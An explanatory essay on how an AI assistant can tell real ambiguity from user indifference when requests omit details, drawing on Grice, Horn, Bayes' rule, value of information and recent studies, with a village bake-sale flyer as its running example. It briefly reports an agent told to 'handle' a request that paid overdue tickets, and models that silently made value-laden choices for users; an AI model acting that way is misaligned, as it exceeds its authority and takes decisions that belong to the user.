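# Telling genuine ambiguity apart from user indifference in instruction following

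## What a missing detail can mean

People leave details out when they instruct an AI assistant, just as they do when they instruct each other. Many assistants can edit files, send messages and place orders as well as write text. When a task needs a missing detail, the assistant must either ask the user or decide for itself. Deciding is harmless if the user doesn't care about the detail but can cause problems if the user does, and the request often gives no sign of whether the user cares.

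A volunteer types, "Make a flyer for Saturday's bake sale in the hall." The village has two halls, and the volunteer means one of them. The request doesn't specify a colour, and the volunteer may well not care. It doesn't specify a paper size either, but the village printer holds A4 and nobody there would expect anything else. The volunteer also forgot to mention the local bakery that is paying for the flour, despite having promised to put its name on the flyer. An assistant that has only this request to go on can't distinguish the missing colour from the missing bakery, because the request mentions neither.

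### Ambiguity and underspecification

A request is ambiguous when it has two or more readings and the user means one of them. It is underspecified when it leaves out a detail that the assistant must settle to act. So the request is ambiguous about the hall and underspecified about the colour, the paper size and the sponsor.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) illustrates the difference with a speaker who has sisters in New York, Kingston and Toronto and says they will visit "one of my sisters". The listener cannot tell where the speaker is going, yet the phrase has a single clear meaning. Another of its examples is an order for filet mignon, which doesn't specify whether the meat should be raw or cooked. The setting supplies that detail, so a diner who gets it raw will protest that this is not what they meant, while a butcher's customer will not. Under a strict linguistic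 definition, it is debatable whether "the hall" is ambiguous, since the word "hall" has one meaning here and only the building is in doubt. It counts as ambiguity in this discussion because the volunteer already has one hall in mind and the assistant has to find out which.

Researchers draw the line between ambiguity and underspecification in different places. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) classifies expressions with an undetermined reference as underspecified, which would include "the hall". For She, Liang and Kang (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*, ambiguity is a property of language itself, while underspecification depends on context, so the same request can be complete in one setting and incomplete in another. The flyer request, for example, would be complete in a village with one hall. Huang, Zhang and colleagues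 (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, add that ambiguity is usually easier to notice than a plain gap, because the competing readings are present in the request. That is less true of "the hall" than of a word with two dictionary senses, because the request looks clear to an assistant that doesn't know there is a second hall.

A more serious disagreement is whether the definition should include importance. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) defines underspecification as the omission of "essential requirements", and *LHAW* (2026), which deals with long tasks for AI agents, reserves the term for requests that an agent cannot complete without the missing information. Under either definition, leaving out a colour that nobody cares about is not underspecification. But the assistant has to work out whether a detail is essential, so a definition that presupposes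 the answer cannot help it. Yang and colleagues concede that people who write instructions may leave a behaviour out because they "simply do not care enough" to specify it. It is safer to call every such omission underspecification and then ask why the detail is missing.

### Six things behind a silence

| Behind the silence | On the flyer | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|
| A definite preference | The sponsor's name, promised and forgotten | Ask before anything goes to print |
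| A presumed default | A4 paper | Use the default without comment |
| Indifference | The background colour | Pick any colour that works |
| Delegation | The layout, which must be readable from across the road | Choose with care and be ready to explain the choice |
| An unformed preference | The style of the drawing | Show two or three different drafts |
| A detail the user never thought of | A line about nuts and other allergens | Raise it and suggest a wording |

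A user is indifferent about a detail when any of the options would satisfy them equally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines indifference formally, using A ≽ B to mean "A is at least as good as B". A person is indifferent between A and B when both A ≽ B and B ≽ A hold. If neither holds, the person has not ranked the two options, and the preference is incomplete. An observer who sees only a shrug cannot tell whether the person has found the options equal or has not finished comparing them.

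Indifference seems to be common. In *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, Gerasimou (2021) let 138 people choose as many options as they liked from each of 50 menus of gift cards. Anyone who ticked a whole menu received a random item from it, so ticking everything was free of risk only for people without a favourite. Of the 100 participants whose choices came reasonably close to a consistent ranking, 83% had at least one tie in that ranking, and the average was more than three. Ties are likely among gift cards of equal value, though, and details of a person's own project may produce fewer.

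Gerasimou also points out that an indifferent person does not care who makes the choice, or whether chance makes it. This separates indifference from delegation, in which the user cares how a detail turns out and wants the assistant to choose it well. A volunteer who says "Do whatever you like with the layout" of the flyer could mean either, but only a delegating volunteer would object if the assistant chose the layout at random.

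A user with an unformed preference has no view on a detail yet but would form one on seeing the options or the result. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoverLLM*, give the example of a user who wants an essay with "a unique tone". When the assistant asks what kind, the user does not know. The user discovers that they want a personal but restrained text only after reading one draft that feels too emotional and another that feels too distant. To study such cases, Kim and colleagues built a simulated user, a language model that plays the user in a test or in training. Theirs has a tree of wishes from vague to specific (an animal, then a pet, then a cat) and can express only those it has already discovered.

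Kim and colleagues instructed two models to help this simulated user find out what it wanted. One mostly asked questions that the user could not answer, and its score for wishes discovered in a drawing task fell from 45.6% to 40.0%. The other offered concrete options, and its score in creative writing rose from 35.2% to 39.0%. The rules of the simulation make vague questions fail, so this result partly follows from the simulation's design. Better evidence comes from 75 human participants, who finished writing tasks faster and were more satisfied with a model trained to explore options with them.

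Showing drafts also risks shaping what the user comes to prefer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some incomplete preferences can resolve in several ways, and nothing in the person's present state determines which. The outcome may then depend on which drafts the assistant happens to show. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that an assistant has more influence over users who begin with no direction, and their simulation excludes such users.

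A default is the option an assistant takes when the user hasn't specified one, and users rely on defaults without noticing. How far they can rely on them depends on the kind of detail. Yang and colleagues took requirements that people had judged important, left them out of the instructions, and checked whether three models from 2024 and early 2025 met them anyway. The models met the requirement almost every time in 41.1% of cases, a figure that rose to 70.7% for format requirements and fell to 22.9% for requirements that apply only under certain conditions, such as warning a traveller about the weather. Stronger models guessed more of the requirements, so current ones probably do better. The gap still matters because paper size is a matter of format, whereas an allergen notice is a conditional requirement, and one that a first-time organiser would not think of. Huang and colleagues observe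 that users can rarely know what the model lacks.

### Two errors and their costs

An assistant can ask about something nobody minds, or it can silently decide something that matters.

A needless question about the background colour takes a little of the volunteer's time. Answering ten such questions takes longer than making the flyer by hand, and the volunteer may answer the one about the hall carelessly because it is mixed in with the others. *Asking What Matters* (2026) found a similar effect in software work, where results often levelled off or got worse as an assistant asked more questions, because the extra answers filled its working text with irrelevant or unusable information.

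When a model silently makes a decision for the user, the harm comes later and the user may never trace it to that decision. *Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) gave five models a stored note that the user prefers short, simple answers, then asked them about 20 choices that depend on the user's own values, such as which kind of life insurance to buy. Without the note, the models picked an option without laying out the trade-off in at most 3% of answers. With it, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so in 38% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 33%, while GPT-6 Luna stayed at 3%. Each figure is based on only 40 answers, but the increases for the first two models are too large to attribute to chance. In one scenario, a parent wonders whether to fly to Edinburgh with two young children or go by train, and the model treats a note about length as permission to choose, recommending the train with two reasons for it and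 none against.

A wrong guess about a missing detail does more harm when more work follows from it. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, studied research agents, which search for sources and write long reports. If the agent interprets a question too broadly and the user finds out only from the finished report, the user has to work out what went wrong, rephrase the request and run the agent again. Some actions can't be undone. She and colleagues describe an agent that is told to "handle" a request and pays overdue tickets.

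Wen and colleagues also studied what people leave out of their questions, using 203 cases in which three junior researchers rephrased a question after reading the agent's answer. In 176 of them, the final version contained something new. The first version had lacked a limit of scope, such as a period or a place, in 45% of these cases, a precise technical term in 37%, and a preference about the answer in 33%. When Wen and colleagues removed such details from existing test questions, removing preferences harmed the answers least. This fits the idea that users care less about such preferences, but an effect was also harder to detect for preferences, because only 150 of the altered questions lacked one, while 477 lacked a limit of scope.

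Avoiding both errors means separating missing information from needed information. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, turn this into a rule. Let Γ(p) be the set of actions that would be acceptable if the user's full preferences were p, and take the intersection over every p that fits what the user has said:

R = ⋂ Γ(p)

If R contains an action, the assistant should take it without settling the open question. If R is empty but each possible preference could be met on its own, the assistant should ask. If no action meets the user's constraints at all, asking about preferences won't help, and the assistant should propose relaxing a constraint. For example, if the two halls share a building and an entrance, a flyer that gives the address is right on either reading, and the assistant need not ask. It should ask if the halls are at opposite ends of the village, because no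 single address would be right on both readings.

Models make most of their errors when they should act without asking. On 4,320 constructed tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made 321 wrong or unreadable decisions, 303 of them where it should have acted. Anthropic's Claude 5 Sonnet made 551, including 468 where it should have acted. Part of this is due to sensitivity to wording. On a separate set of paired tasks, spelling out the required form of the answer raised the share of pairs that GPT-6 Astra got right from 77% to 98%.

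The rule works in these tasks because Li and colleagues list every possible preference in advance. Outside these tasks, any colour will displease someone, so R would be empty for the flyer's background and the assistant would have to ask. A practical assistant has to consider how likely the user is to have a strong view and how bad a wrong choice would be. Decision theorists use these to estimate the value of information, which is how much getting an answer before acting improves the expected result.

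### Ask, assume or stay silent

An assistant can respond to a missing detail in three ways. It can ask the user a clarifying question before acting. It can act on a stated assumption, telling the user what it chose so that they can correct it ("I've put the main hall; tell me if you meant the other one"). Or it can make a choice without mentioning it.

Wen and colleagues sorted the behaviour of three research agents in nearly this way, using the labels Ask, Assume and Unaware. Unaware was the most common label for every agent, and agents that did notice a gap usually stated an assumption instead of asking. But "Unaware" may be too strong, because a model that fills a gap without saying so may still be able to recognise it. Su and Cardie (2026) found in *Knowing but Not Showing* that models often recognise an ambiguous question when asked to judge it, but overwhelmingly answer it directly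 when it comes as an ordinary question.

In three of the four conditions studied by Wen and colleagues, runs in which the agent stated an assumption lost more quality than runs in which it noticed nothing. Wen and colleagues suggest that the gaps an agent notices are the harder ones. If so, the comparison is weak evidence about whether stating assumptions helps. A stated assumption also helps only if the user reads it while they can still act on it, and the study scored reports before any correction. A volunteer who sees the wrong hall on a draft can fix it with one more message, but once 200 copies are printed, the stated assumption can only explain the mistake.

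### What researchers can observe

Studies of how to tell these cases apart use words, choices, corrections and outcomes as indirect evidence of indifference. A user who says "I don't care" may be indifferent, may be delegating the decision, or may not have formed a preference. Silence is even harder to interpret, although the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation suggest what a cooperative speaker would have mentioned. Choices can reveal preferences, but they leave what the economist Danan, in *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness*, calls "the usual problem of eliciting indifference". A person who takes the blue flyer may like blue or may have had to take something. Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, argue that an observer may be able to separate the indifferent from the undecided by their choices, but an assistant rarely sees one user choose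 the same detail often enough. A correction shows that the user minded, while the lack of one may only mean that the user never noticed. Hidden-detail tests measure outcomes by removing details from a complete request and checking whether the assistant recovers them, but an assistant can succeed by guessing. In a check by Huang and colleagues, a model that could not ask questions still answered 58% to 69% of medical questions correctly from incomplete case notes. Researchers can specify indifference when they write a simulated user, and *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) distinguishes "the user is indifferent" from "the description does not state a preference", but real volunteers come without such a description.

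## What leaving a detail out communicates

People learn a lot from what others leave out. If a host asks about allergies and a guest mentions only nuts, the host will feel free to serve eggs. An assistant can similarly infer that the bake sale volunteer would have mentioned the flyer's background colour if it mattered. This inference works for some details but fails badly for others, such as the allergen notice, which the volunteer never thought of.

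### Grice's maxims

Paul Grice gave the classic account of such inferences in *Logic and Conversation* (1975). He argued that people normally treat a conversation as a joint effort. Under his cooperative principle, each person contributes what the shared purpose requires at that stage. Several maxims spell this out. The two maxims of quantity are "Make your contribution as informative as is required" and do not make it more informative than that. The maxim of relation is "Be relevant", and others concern truth and clarity. Grice worded the maxims for exchanges of information, but he added that the scheme should also cover attempts to direct what other people do, which include instructions. He illustrated quantity with someone mending a car who needs four screws and expects a helper to hand over four, rather than two or six.

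Sometimes a speaker's words fit the maxims only if the speaker also thinks something further. Grice calls that further thought an implicature, and he insists that a listener must be able to work it out by argument. For the flyer, the argument runs like this:

1. The volunteer asked for a flyer and named no colour.
2. Nothing suggests that the volunteer is being uncooperative.
3. Nobody can make the flyer without settling on a colour, so a volunteer who wanted a particular one should have named it, by the first maxim of quantity.
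4. The volunteer named none, so they do not want a particular one.
5. The volunteer knows that the assistant can work this out and did nothing to prevent it.
6. So the volunteer wants the assistant to conclude that any colour will do, or is at least willing to let it.

Step 4 is the weak point because it holds only if the volunteer knew there were colours to choose from, thought about the colour while writing, and did not expect the assistant to arrive at the right one unaided. A volunteer who believes that the village printer only prints in black has no reason to mention green, however much they would like it. Another may have been thinking about cakes and not considered the colour. A third may belong to a group whose flyers have been green for years and assume that the assistant has seen them.

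In Grice's best-known example, a teacher writes a reference for a pupil who has applied for a philosophy job, and mentions only the pupil's good English and regular attendance. The reader may conclude that the teacher thinks the pupil is no good at philosophy, but Grice first rules out other explanations for the omission. The teacher is willing to cooperate, because otherwise he would not have written at all. He knows the candidate's abilities, because the candidate is his pupil. He also knows that the reader wants more information. An assistant given a ten-word request that doesn't mention colour can usually rule out a refusal to cooperate, but little else.

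In another example, two people are planning a trip through France, and one asks where a friend lives. The other answers, "Somewhere in the South of France", which is less specific than the first person needs. The listener concludes that the speaker doesn't know the town, since naming one without evidence would break a maxim about truth. A user may likewise leave out the flyer's starting time because they don't know it, and an assistant that took the omission for indifference would invent a time for a real event.

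Grice accepts that a listener often can't narrow the explanations down to one. The speaker then conveys an "either/or" over all of them, and the list may be open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on implicature lists this indeterminacy as a problem for theories built on principles like Grice's. It also lists overgeneration, which means predicting implicatures that speakers do not convey. For example, the volunteer did not mention the flyer's typeface, margins, file name or allergens, and the six steps would predict that the volunteer conveyed indifference about every one of them.

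Similar reasoning can also support the opposite conclusion. Buccola and Haida, in *Obligatory irrelevance and the computation of ignorance inferences*, work out the consequences of a proposal by the linguist Danny Fox that whenever a fact is relevant to a conversation, whether the speaker believes it is relevant too. If something similar holds for wishes, a volunteer with no wish about the colour has a reason to say so, and "any colour" is only two words. The assistant could then argue that a volunteer who didn't mind would have written it. The maxims alone do not favour either argument, but habit probably favours reading silence as indifference, since few people list the things they have no wishes about.

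### Silence and the usual case

Grice noticed that listeners interpret "a" plus a noun differently in different sentences. "I broke a finger yesterday" conveys that the speaker broke one of their own fingers. If someone says that a friend went into a house and found a tortoise inside the front door, listeners assume that the house was not the friend's own. "I have been sitting in a car all morning" suggests nothing either way about whose car it was. Grice explained the house example by his first maxim of quantity. When a speaker is less specific than a listener might expect, the listener assumes that the speaker was not in a position to be more specific.

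The linguist Laurence Horn based a theory on the contrast between the finger and the house. In *Toward a new taxonomy for pragmatic inference* (1984), he kept the maxims about truth and reduced the rest to two principles that pull against each other. By the Q principle (for quantity), speakers say as much as they can, so a listener may infer that whatever a speaker left out does not hold, as with the house. By the R principle (for relation), speakers say no more than they must, so a listener may fill the gap with the stereotypical case, as with the finger. Allott's *Conversational implicature* (2018) explains that Horn and other later linguists wanted fewer principles because they were looking for a procedure that a mind could carry out, whereas Grice had shown how implicatures could arise in principle.

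Horn's two principles support different conclusions about the flyer. The volunteer's silence about colour suggests, by Q, that any colour will do. Their silence about paper size suggests, by R, that it should be A4. The assistant can't tell from the request alone which principle applies to which detail. That depends on whether the people involved share an idea of the usual case, as they do for paper size in the village but not for background colour.

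In practice, the assistant often doesn't need to choose between the two principles. If there is a usual option, taking it is safe under both, because a volunteer who would accept any paper will also accept A4. Treating silence as indifference is less safe, because the assistant might pick a square format to make the flyer stand out, and the volunteer would discover at the printer's that it doesn't fit. But what is usual depends on the user's surroundings, which the assistant may not know. An assistant that has learned mostly from American documents may assume US Letter is the usual size. Models seem to do better on details with a widely shared usual option, such as the format requirements that Yang and colleagues tested.

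Horn also drew on wordings that are longer than necessary. In Grice's example, a reviewer writes that Miss X "produced a series of sounds" corresponding closely to the score of a song, instead of writing that she "sang" it. Readers conclude that she sang dreadfully. Horn generalised this into a division of labour, in which short, ordinary wording conveys the ordinary case and roundabout wording suggests something unusual. "Make a flyer" therefore gives the assistant good reason to make an ordinary flyer, but a volunteer who writes "make some kind of printed thing we can put through doors" may well have avoided the word "flyer" on purpose.

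Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson went further than Horn and gave up the maxims altogether. Their relevance theory, as Allott describes it, relies on a single communicative principle of relevance. In this theory, an utterance is more relevant the more a listener gains from it and the less effort it takes to process, and speaking to someone encourages them to expect that the words are worth the effort. So the listener tries the most accessible interpretation first and stops as soon as one meets that expectation. For the flyer, an ordinary A4 sheet comes to mind first, and the listener looks no further. When the volunteer does mention a detail, such as "on a cream background", it takes extra effort to process, so the listener expects the cream to matter.

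An omission can also be less informative because the speaker may just be saving effort. Sperber and Wilson expect speakers to be only as relevant as their abilities and preferences allow, and many speakers prefer to save themselves trouble. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) connects underspecified requests with the linguist George Zipf's "principle of least effort". A volunteer typing on a phone may want a green flyer but leave the colour out because it is quicker to correct the first draft. Doing this to a human designer would be a little rude and might add a day to the work. An assistant returns a draft in seconds and asking it for changes isn't rude, so its users have less reason than Grice's speakers to put everything into the first message.

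### Wordings that mark indifference

A user can also express indifference in words. English speakers use "whatever" and "whoever" to convey ignorance or indifference. A person who says "Whatever is in that tin smells burnt" doesn't know what is in the tin. A person who says "The children ate whatever was on the table" may know that it was flapjack, and conveys that the children would have eaten anything else just as readily.

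Linguists call these the ignorance reading and the indifference reading. Condoravdi (2008), in *Whatever*, describes the implication of the first as epistemic, or about what someone knows, and that of the second as counterfactual. The counterfactual analysis comes from Kai von Fintel (2000), in a paper also titled *Whatever*. On his analysis, a speaker who says the sentence about the children takes for granted that they would have eaten something different if that had been on the table instead. Earlier class notes by von Fintel and Heim (1999) show how strongly "whatever" is tied to the ignorance reading with the sentence "Whatever John ate was an apple." If "whatever John ate" meant only "the thing John ate", the sentence would be fine. It sounds wrong because the speaker first signals not knowing what John ate and then names it.

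Instructions with "whatever" or "whichever" are easy to mistake for a free choice, both when the writer doesn't mind what the answer is and when they don't know it. Suppose the volunteer writes "Print it on whatever paper is in the tray" and "Put down whichever hall the committee booked." The volunteer doesn't mind which paper it is and doesn't know which hall it is. But each instruction contains a rule for finding the answer, and the volunteer does care that the assistant follows it by checking the tray and looking up the booking. "Use any paper" contains no such rule, so the assistant can choose.

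Plain words like "a" and "somebody" give weaker evidence. *Modal inferences in marked indefinites* (Aloni and Port, 2011) starts from two examples. "Somebody arrived late" suggests that the speaker doesn't know who, and "You may bring a friend" suggests that any friend is welcome. The speaker can take back either suggestion without contradiction, by adding "Namely Mary" to the first or "Don't bring John though" to the second. So a volunteer who writes "You can put a photo on it" has probably allowed any photo, but has not committed to that.

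Aloni and Port point out that many languages have special forms that carry the extra meaning. In Spanish, *algún* before a noun signals that the speaker cannot say which one, while *cualquiera* after the noun marks a random choice, so *un color cualquiera* is a colour that somebody picks without caring which. English comes close with "any old colour". *Free Choice Items and Alternatives* (Aloni and van Rooij, 2005) studies indefinites that do not separate the two cases and convey "ignorance or indifference". It derives that inference by Grice's kind of reasoning, in two steps. Roughly, the listener first assumes that the speaker has shared everything relevant they know, and then that the speaker is as well informed as the first assumption permits. After both steps, the listener can be fairly sure that the speaker is not holding back a definite answer, but still can't tell whether the speaker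 doesn't know or doesn't care.

The wordings below would all help an assistant with the flyer, though some settle more than others.

| The volunteer writes | What it conveys | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|
| "Any colour will do" | Indifference among ordinary colours | Pick one that leaves the text readable |
| "Whatever paper is in the tray" | Indifference about the paper, with a rule for finding it | Check the tray and use what is there |
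| "Whichever hall the committee booked" | Ignorance about the hall, with a rule for finding it | Look up the booking, or ask who would know |
| "The layout you think works best" | Delegation | Choose with care |
| "The usual size" | A presumed default | Use it if the assistant knows what is usual for this user |
| "Some sort of drawing" | Ignorance, indifference or an unformed preference | Offer drafts that differ |
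| "Whatever colour you like" | Indifference or delegation | Choose with care, which suits both |

Even the clearest of these wordings has unstated limits. A volunteer who writes "any colour" means any colour people normally use on flyers, and would object to black text on a black background.

### How much silence is worth

Grice's argument ends in a yes or a no, while an assistant needs to know how likely it is that a silent user cares. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, supplies this from three numbers. Let *c* be the share of users who care about a detail, *m* the share of those users who mention it, and *n* the share of the remaining users who mention it anyway. Then

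P(cares | silent) = c(1 − m) / [c(1 − m) + (1 − c)(1 − n)]

Suppose 1,000 people ask for a flyer and 30% of them care about the colour. If 80% of those 300 mention it, 60 stay silent. If 5% of the other 700 mention a colour anyway, 665 stay silent. Of the 725 silent users, 60 care, or about 8%, compared with 30% of all users. Grice's conclusion that any colour will do is therefore right for most of the silent users.

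Now suppose that only 30% of the users who care mention the colour. Then 210 of them stay silent, along with the same 665 who don't care, and the chance that a silent user cares is 24%, barely lower than the 30% the assistant started with. Silence is evidence of indifference only to the extent that users who care mention a detail more often than users who don't.

Grice's premises affect how high *m* is. Users who know the options, think of them and don't expect the assistant to guess will mostly mention what they care about. The second premise fails for the allergen notice, because few organisers think of it. If 90% of organisers would want the notice once someone raised it, 10% of those think to ask for it, and 5% of those who wouldn't want it ask anyway, the chance that a silent organiser would want it is just under 90%. The assistant has learned almost nothing from the silence and should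 go by what organisers generally want.

*m* also varies between users. A volunteer who specifies the typeface, margins and border thickness but not the colour has shown that they mention what they care about, so their silence about the colour is better evidence of indifference than the same silence from a volunteer who wrote ten words. Custom matters too, because if most indifferent users usually wrote "any colour", the ones who wrote nothing would be more likely to care.

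Small chances also add up over a whole request. A flyer may involve ten details like the colour, each with an 8% chance that the silent user cares. If these chances were independent, there would be a 58% chance that the user cares about at least one detail. At 24% each, it would be 94%. The true figures would be lower because the details are not independent: a terse user is terse about everything. Still, even when an assistant is right to treat each silence as indifference, it can be wrong to assume that the user cares about none of the details. Whether an 8% chance is small enough to go ahead without asking depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

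### What people mention

The figures of 80% and 30% are only illustrations, and measured rates are harder to find. Laban and Hayashi cite a 34% figure from *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) that measures something different in the original paper. They describe it as how often annotators who had to reproduce complete instructions in a chat revealed the whole instruction, which looks like the rate the formula needs.

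In their main study, Chang and colleagues asked 650 online workers to answer multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics or morals from a standard test with the help of a chatbot, either GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8b. In 34% of conversations, the user's first real message was a near-exact rephrasing of the question, the chatbot answered it, and the user submitted that answer. This figure excludes users who typed out the whole question but rejected the chatbot's answer, so the share of first messages that came close to the full question is at least 34% and may be a good deal higher. It also doesn't count users who supplied the rest of the question in later messages.

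Even if the 34% were correct, it would not be the *m* in the formula, because it describes whole questions and *m* concerns a single detail. People can include each detail fairly reliably and still send mostly incomplete requests: if a question has five essential details and people include each one 81% of the time, independently, they will include all five only about 34% of the time.

*ChatBench* shows that people leave out things that matter to them. Chang and colleagues looked at questions that a chatbot had answered correctly 50 times out of 50 when given the full text, but that a user and the same chatbot got wrong together. In 69% of the more than 300 such conversations with GPT-4o, the user had not opened with a near-exact rephrasing of the question. Often the user had asked a related but different question, for instance one without information that a maths problem needed. GPT-4o gave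 the correct answer in only 36% of these conversations. Indifference is a poor explanation for these gaps, because users had the question in front of them and earned ten cents for every correct answer. Effort is a better explanation, because the researchers had disabled copy and paste and users had to type every word. Some users may also have asked only about the part they could not do themselves, which is a sensible way to use a chatbot.

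People who write their own requests often hold details back for later. *Re-Finding Found Things*, from 2003, examined dialogues in which people directed a search for information they had found before. In 19 of the 24 dialogues, the opening statement of the goal was incomplete. About three quarters of what people included was context, such as "San Francisco" or "Chinese restaurant", and the rest named the thing they were after, such as an address. They kept giving incomplete goals in later tasks, which suggests they meant to proceed step by step. People who work like this do not treat the first message as their only chance to mention something, although Grice's argument about the colour seems to assume they do.

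Users also sometimes leave details out because they forget them. *Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents* (2026) describes 15 people who consulted chatbots about their health. One added a symptom late, saying "I should have mentioned it's worse at night". Participants who added a missing detail like this then asked whether it changed the advice. Some restarted the conversation because they thought that was the only way to stop an early omission from affecting everything that followed.

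People also leave out details because they seem too obvious to state. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) collects messages that students sent to ChatGPT after it had misread them. One wrote "no i mean without using boolean". Another, who wanted an essay about 300 words shorter, had to add that ChatGPT should "keep the whole essay". That student had probably taken this for granted, as Horn's R principle predicts. The examples cannot show how common such misreadings are, because they come from a category of messages that correct misreadings.

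Once a draft exists, the user has a second chance to speak up. *Is That Clear?* (2026) measured how often people take it. Its 180 participants read a chatbot's responses, some of which contained a planted error, and could write follow-up requests. When the chatbot had not asked clarifying questions beforehand, participants named the error in writing in 38% of cases. At the end of the study they claimed to have noticed it in 50%, and to have noticed or suspected it in 73%. Some of these claims may be hindsight. But if they are right, and everyone who reported an error had also noticed it, about a quarter of the errors that people noticed went unreported. Setting *m* to 38% in the colour example, and keeping the other numbers the same, gives a 22% chance that a user who accepts the draft without comment minds the colour.

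When the chatbot had asked clarifying questions, participants named the planted error less often (30% of cases) and agreed more often with the paragraph that contained it (66% against 57%). They also wrote follow-up requests of any kind on fewer trials (40% against 54%). Perhaps people check less carefully once an assistant has shown that it asks questions. The evidence for a drop in error reports is weak, because the share of requests that pointed out an error did not differ significantly across all trials, including those without an error. If the drop is real, an assistant that has just asked three questions should read less into the user's silence about everything else.

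The formula also needs *n*, the share of users who mention a detail they don't care about. Grice had doubts about the maxim against saying too much. He thought excess information might merely waste time, but also that it could mislead listeners who look for a point in it. Engelhardt, Bailey and Ferreira (2006) tested the maxim in *Do speakers and listeners observe the Gricean Maxim of Quantity?* Speakers who had to identify objects gave more description than necessary almost a third of the time. Listeners did not rate the longer descriptions as worse, but their eye movements suggested that the extra words confused them.

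Listeners look for a reason why a speaker used an adjective. Julie Sedivy and colleagues (1999) tracked people's eyes as they followed instructions such as "Pick up the tall glass". People found the tall glass sooner when a short glass stood nearby, as if they had reasoned that a speaker would say "tall" only to distinguish it from another glass. Psychologists call this a contrastive inference. Sedivy (2003) later found that colour words do not reliably have this effect, apparently because speakers mention colours whether or not they need to.

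This affects how much an assistant can infer when a user does mention a colour. In the first version of the colour example, 275 of the 1,000 users name a colour, and 240 of them, or 87%, care about it. In the second version, the share is 72%. If indifferent users named a colour 20% of the time instead of 5%, the share would fall to 63% in the first version and 39% in the second. The assistant should still use the colour, since doing so has no downside. But if the colour makes the text hard to read, the assistant has some reason to suggest another.

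## When a question is worth asking

In 1961, Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer showed how to calculate whether an experiment is worth running. An assistant can use the same calculation to decide whether to ask a volunteer what colour a flyer should be, when the volunteer hasn't mentioned colour and there is an 8% chance they care.

### The value of an answer

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, set out the calculation for AI assistants. Let θ be what the user wants, b(θ) the probability that the assistant gives to each possibility, and U(θ, a) how good the action a would be if the user wanted θ. An assistant that acts at once should take the action with the best average result, which is worth

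V(b) = max_a Σ_θ b(θ) U(θ, a)

A reply y to the question q changes the probabilities from b to b_y, and the assistant then takes the best action under the new ones. It doesn't know in advance which reply it will get, so it averages over them. The value of information is the improvement:

VoI(q) = Σ_y p(y | q) V(b_y) − V(b)

The assistant subtracts the burden the question places on the user from this value. It asks the question with the largest positive result, recalculates after the reply, and acts once no question has a positive result.

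Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 70% chance that the volunteer means the main hall and a 30% chance that they mean the small one. A flyer with the right hall is worth 10 and a flyer with the wrong hall is worth 0. If the assistant doesn't ask, its best choice is to print the main hall, which is worth 7 on average. Getting an answer first means it always prints the right hall, which raises the value by 3 to 10. If the inconvenience of being asked takes away 1, asking leaves the volunteer 2 better off.

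Now suppose the volunteer is indifferent about the colour. The assistant may have no idea which of four colours they would name if it asked, but the flyer would be equally good in any of them. V is the same before and after the reply, so the value of information is zero, however many colours there are.

The value of a question is separate from how much uncertainty it removes. Information theorists measure uncertainty as entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. A choice among four equally likely colours has 2 bits of uncertainty, and a choice between two halls with probabilities of 70% and 30% has 0.88. Asking about the colour would remove more than twice as much uncertainty as asking about the hall, but only the hall question can improve the flyer.

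An assistant can rarely be certain that a user is indifferent. Suppose a volunteer doesn't say which of four colours to use for an event, and there is an 8% chance that they have a favourite. A random guess would miss that favourite three times out of four. If a wrong colour does the volunteer 2 units of harm, asking prevents 0.08 × 0.75 × 2 = 0.12 units on average. But the committee might colour-code its events, so that the wrong colour would send people to a different one. If that does the volunteer 20 units of harm, asking prevents 1.2 units on average at the same odds.

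| Question | Uncertainty | Gain from the answer | Gain after a cost of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which hall? | 0.88 bits | 3 | 2 |
| Which colour, if the volunteer is indifferent? | 2 bits | 0 | −1 |
| Which colour, with an 8% chance of caring and a loss of 2? | 2 bits | 0.12 | −0.88 |
| Which colour, with an 8% chance of caring and a loss of 20? | 2 bits | 1.2 | 0.2 |

A detail can also matter a great deal and still not be worth a question. Most organisers who don't mention an allergen notice would want one, so the assistant should add it and tell them it did. A question would help only the few who don't want the notice, and an unnecessary line on the flyer does them little harm.

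Occasionally a question is worth asking even when the assistant is sure of the reply. According to *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), an answer can change what the assistant is authorised to do, as well as its beliefs and the value of its actions. For example, the assistant may be confident that the committee will pay for 200 copies, but it still needs someone to agree before it places the order.

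In theory, an answer can never make the result worse on average, apart from the time and effort of asking, because the model can still take the action that looked best beforehand. But models sometimes handle answers badly, which is why extra answers made software worse in *Asking What Matters*.

An assistant using this calculation can also miss a good question if it considers details one at a time. Ten details worth 0.12 each would never justify ten questions, but together they are worth 1.2. A single open question, such as "Is there anything you particularly want on it?", could cover all ten for a penalty of 1, if the volunteer can think of what they want. Dong and colleagues' assistant could not ask this because they limited it to yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions to keep the number of possible replies manageable.

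People weigh some of the same factors when deciding whether to ask. In *Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026), 125 people chose replies to questions such as a customer asking which drinks a bar has. When the customer was equally likely to want a cocktail or a soft drink, participants were more likely to ask which kind the customer wanted than when the preference was almost certain, but only if the menu was long. With a short menu, they tended to list everything, which takes little effort and makes the question unnecessary.

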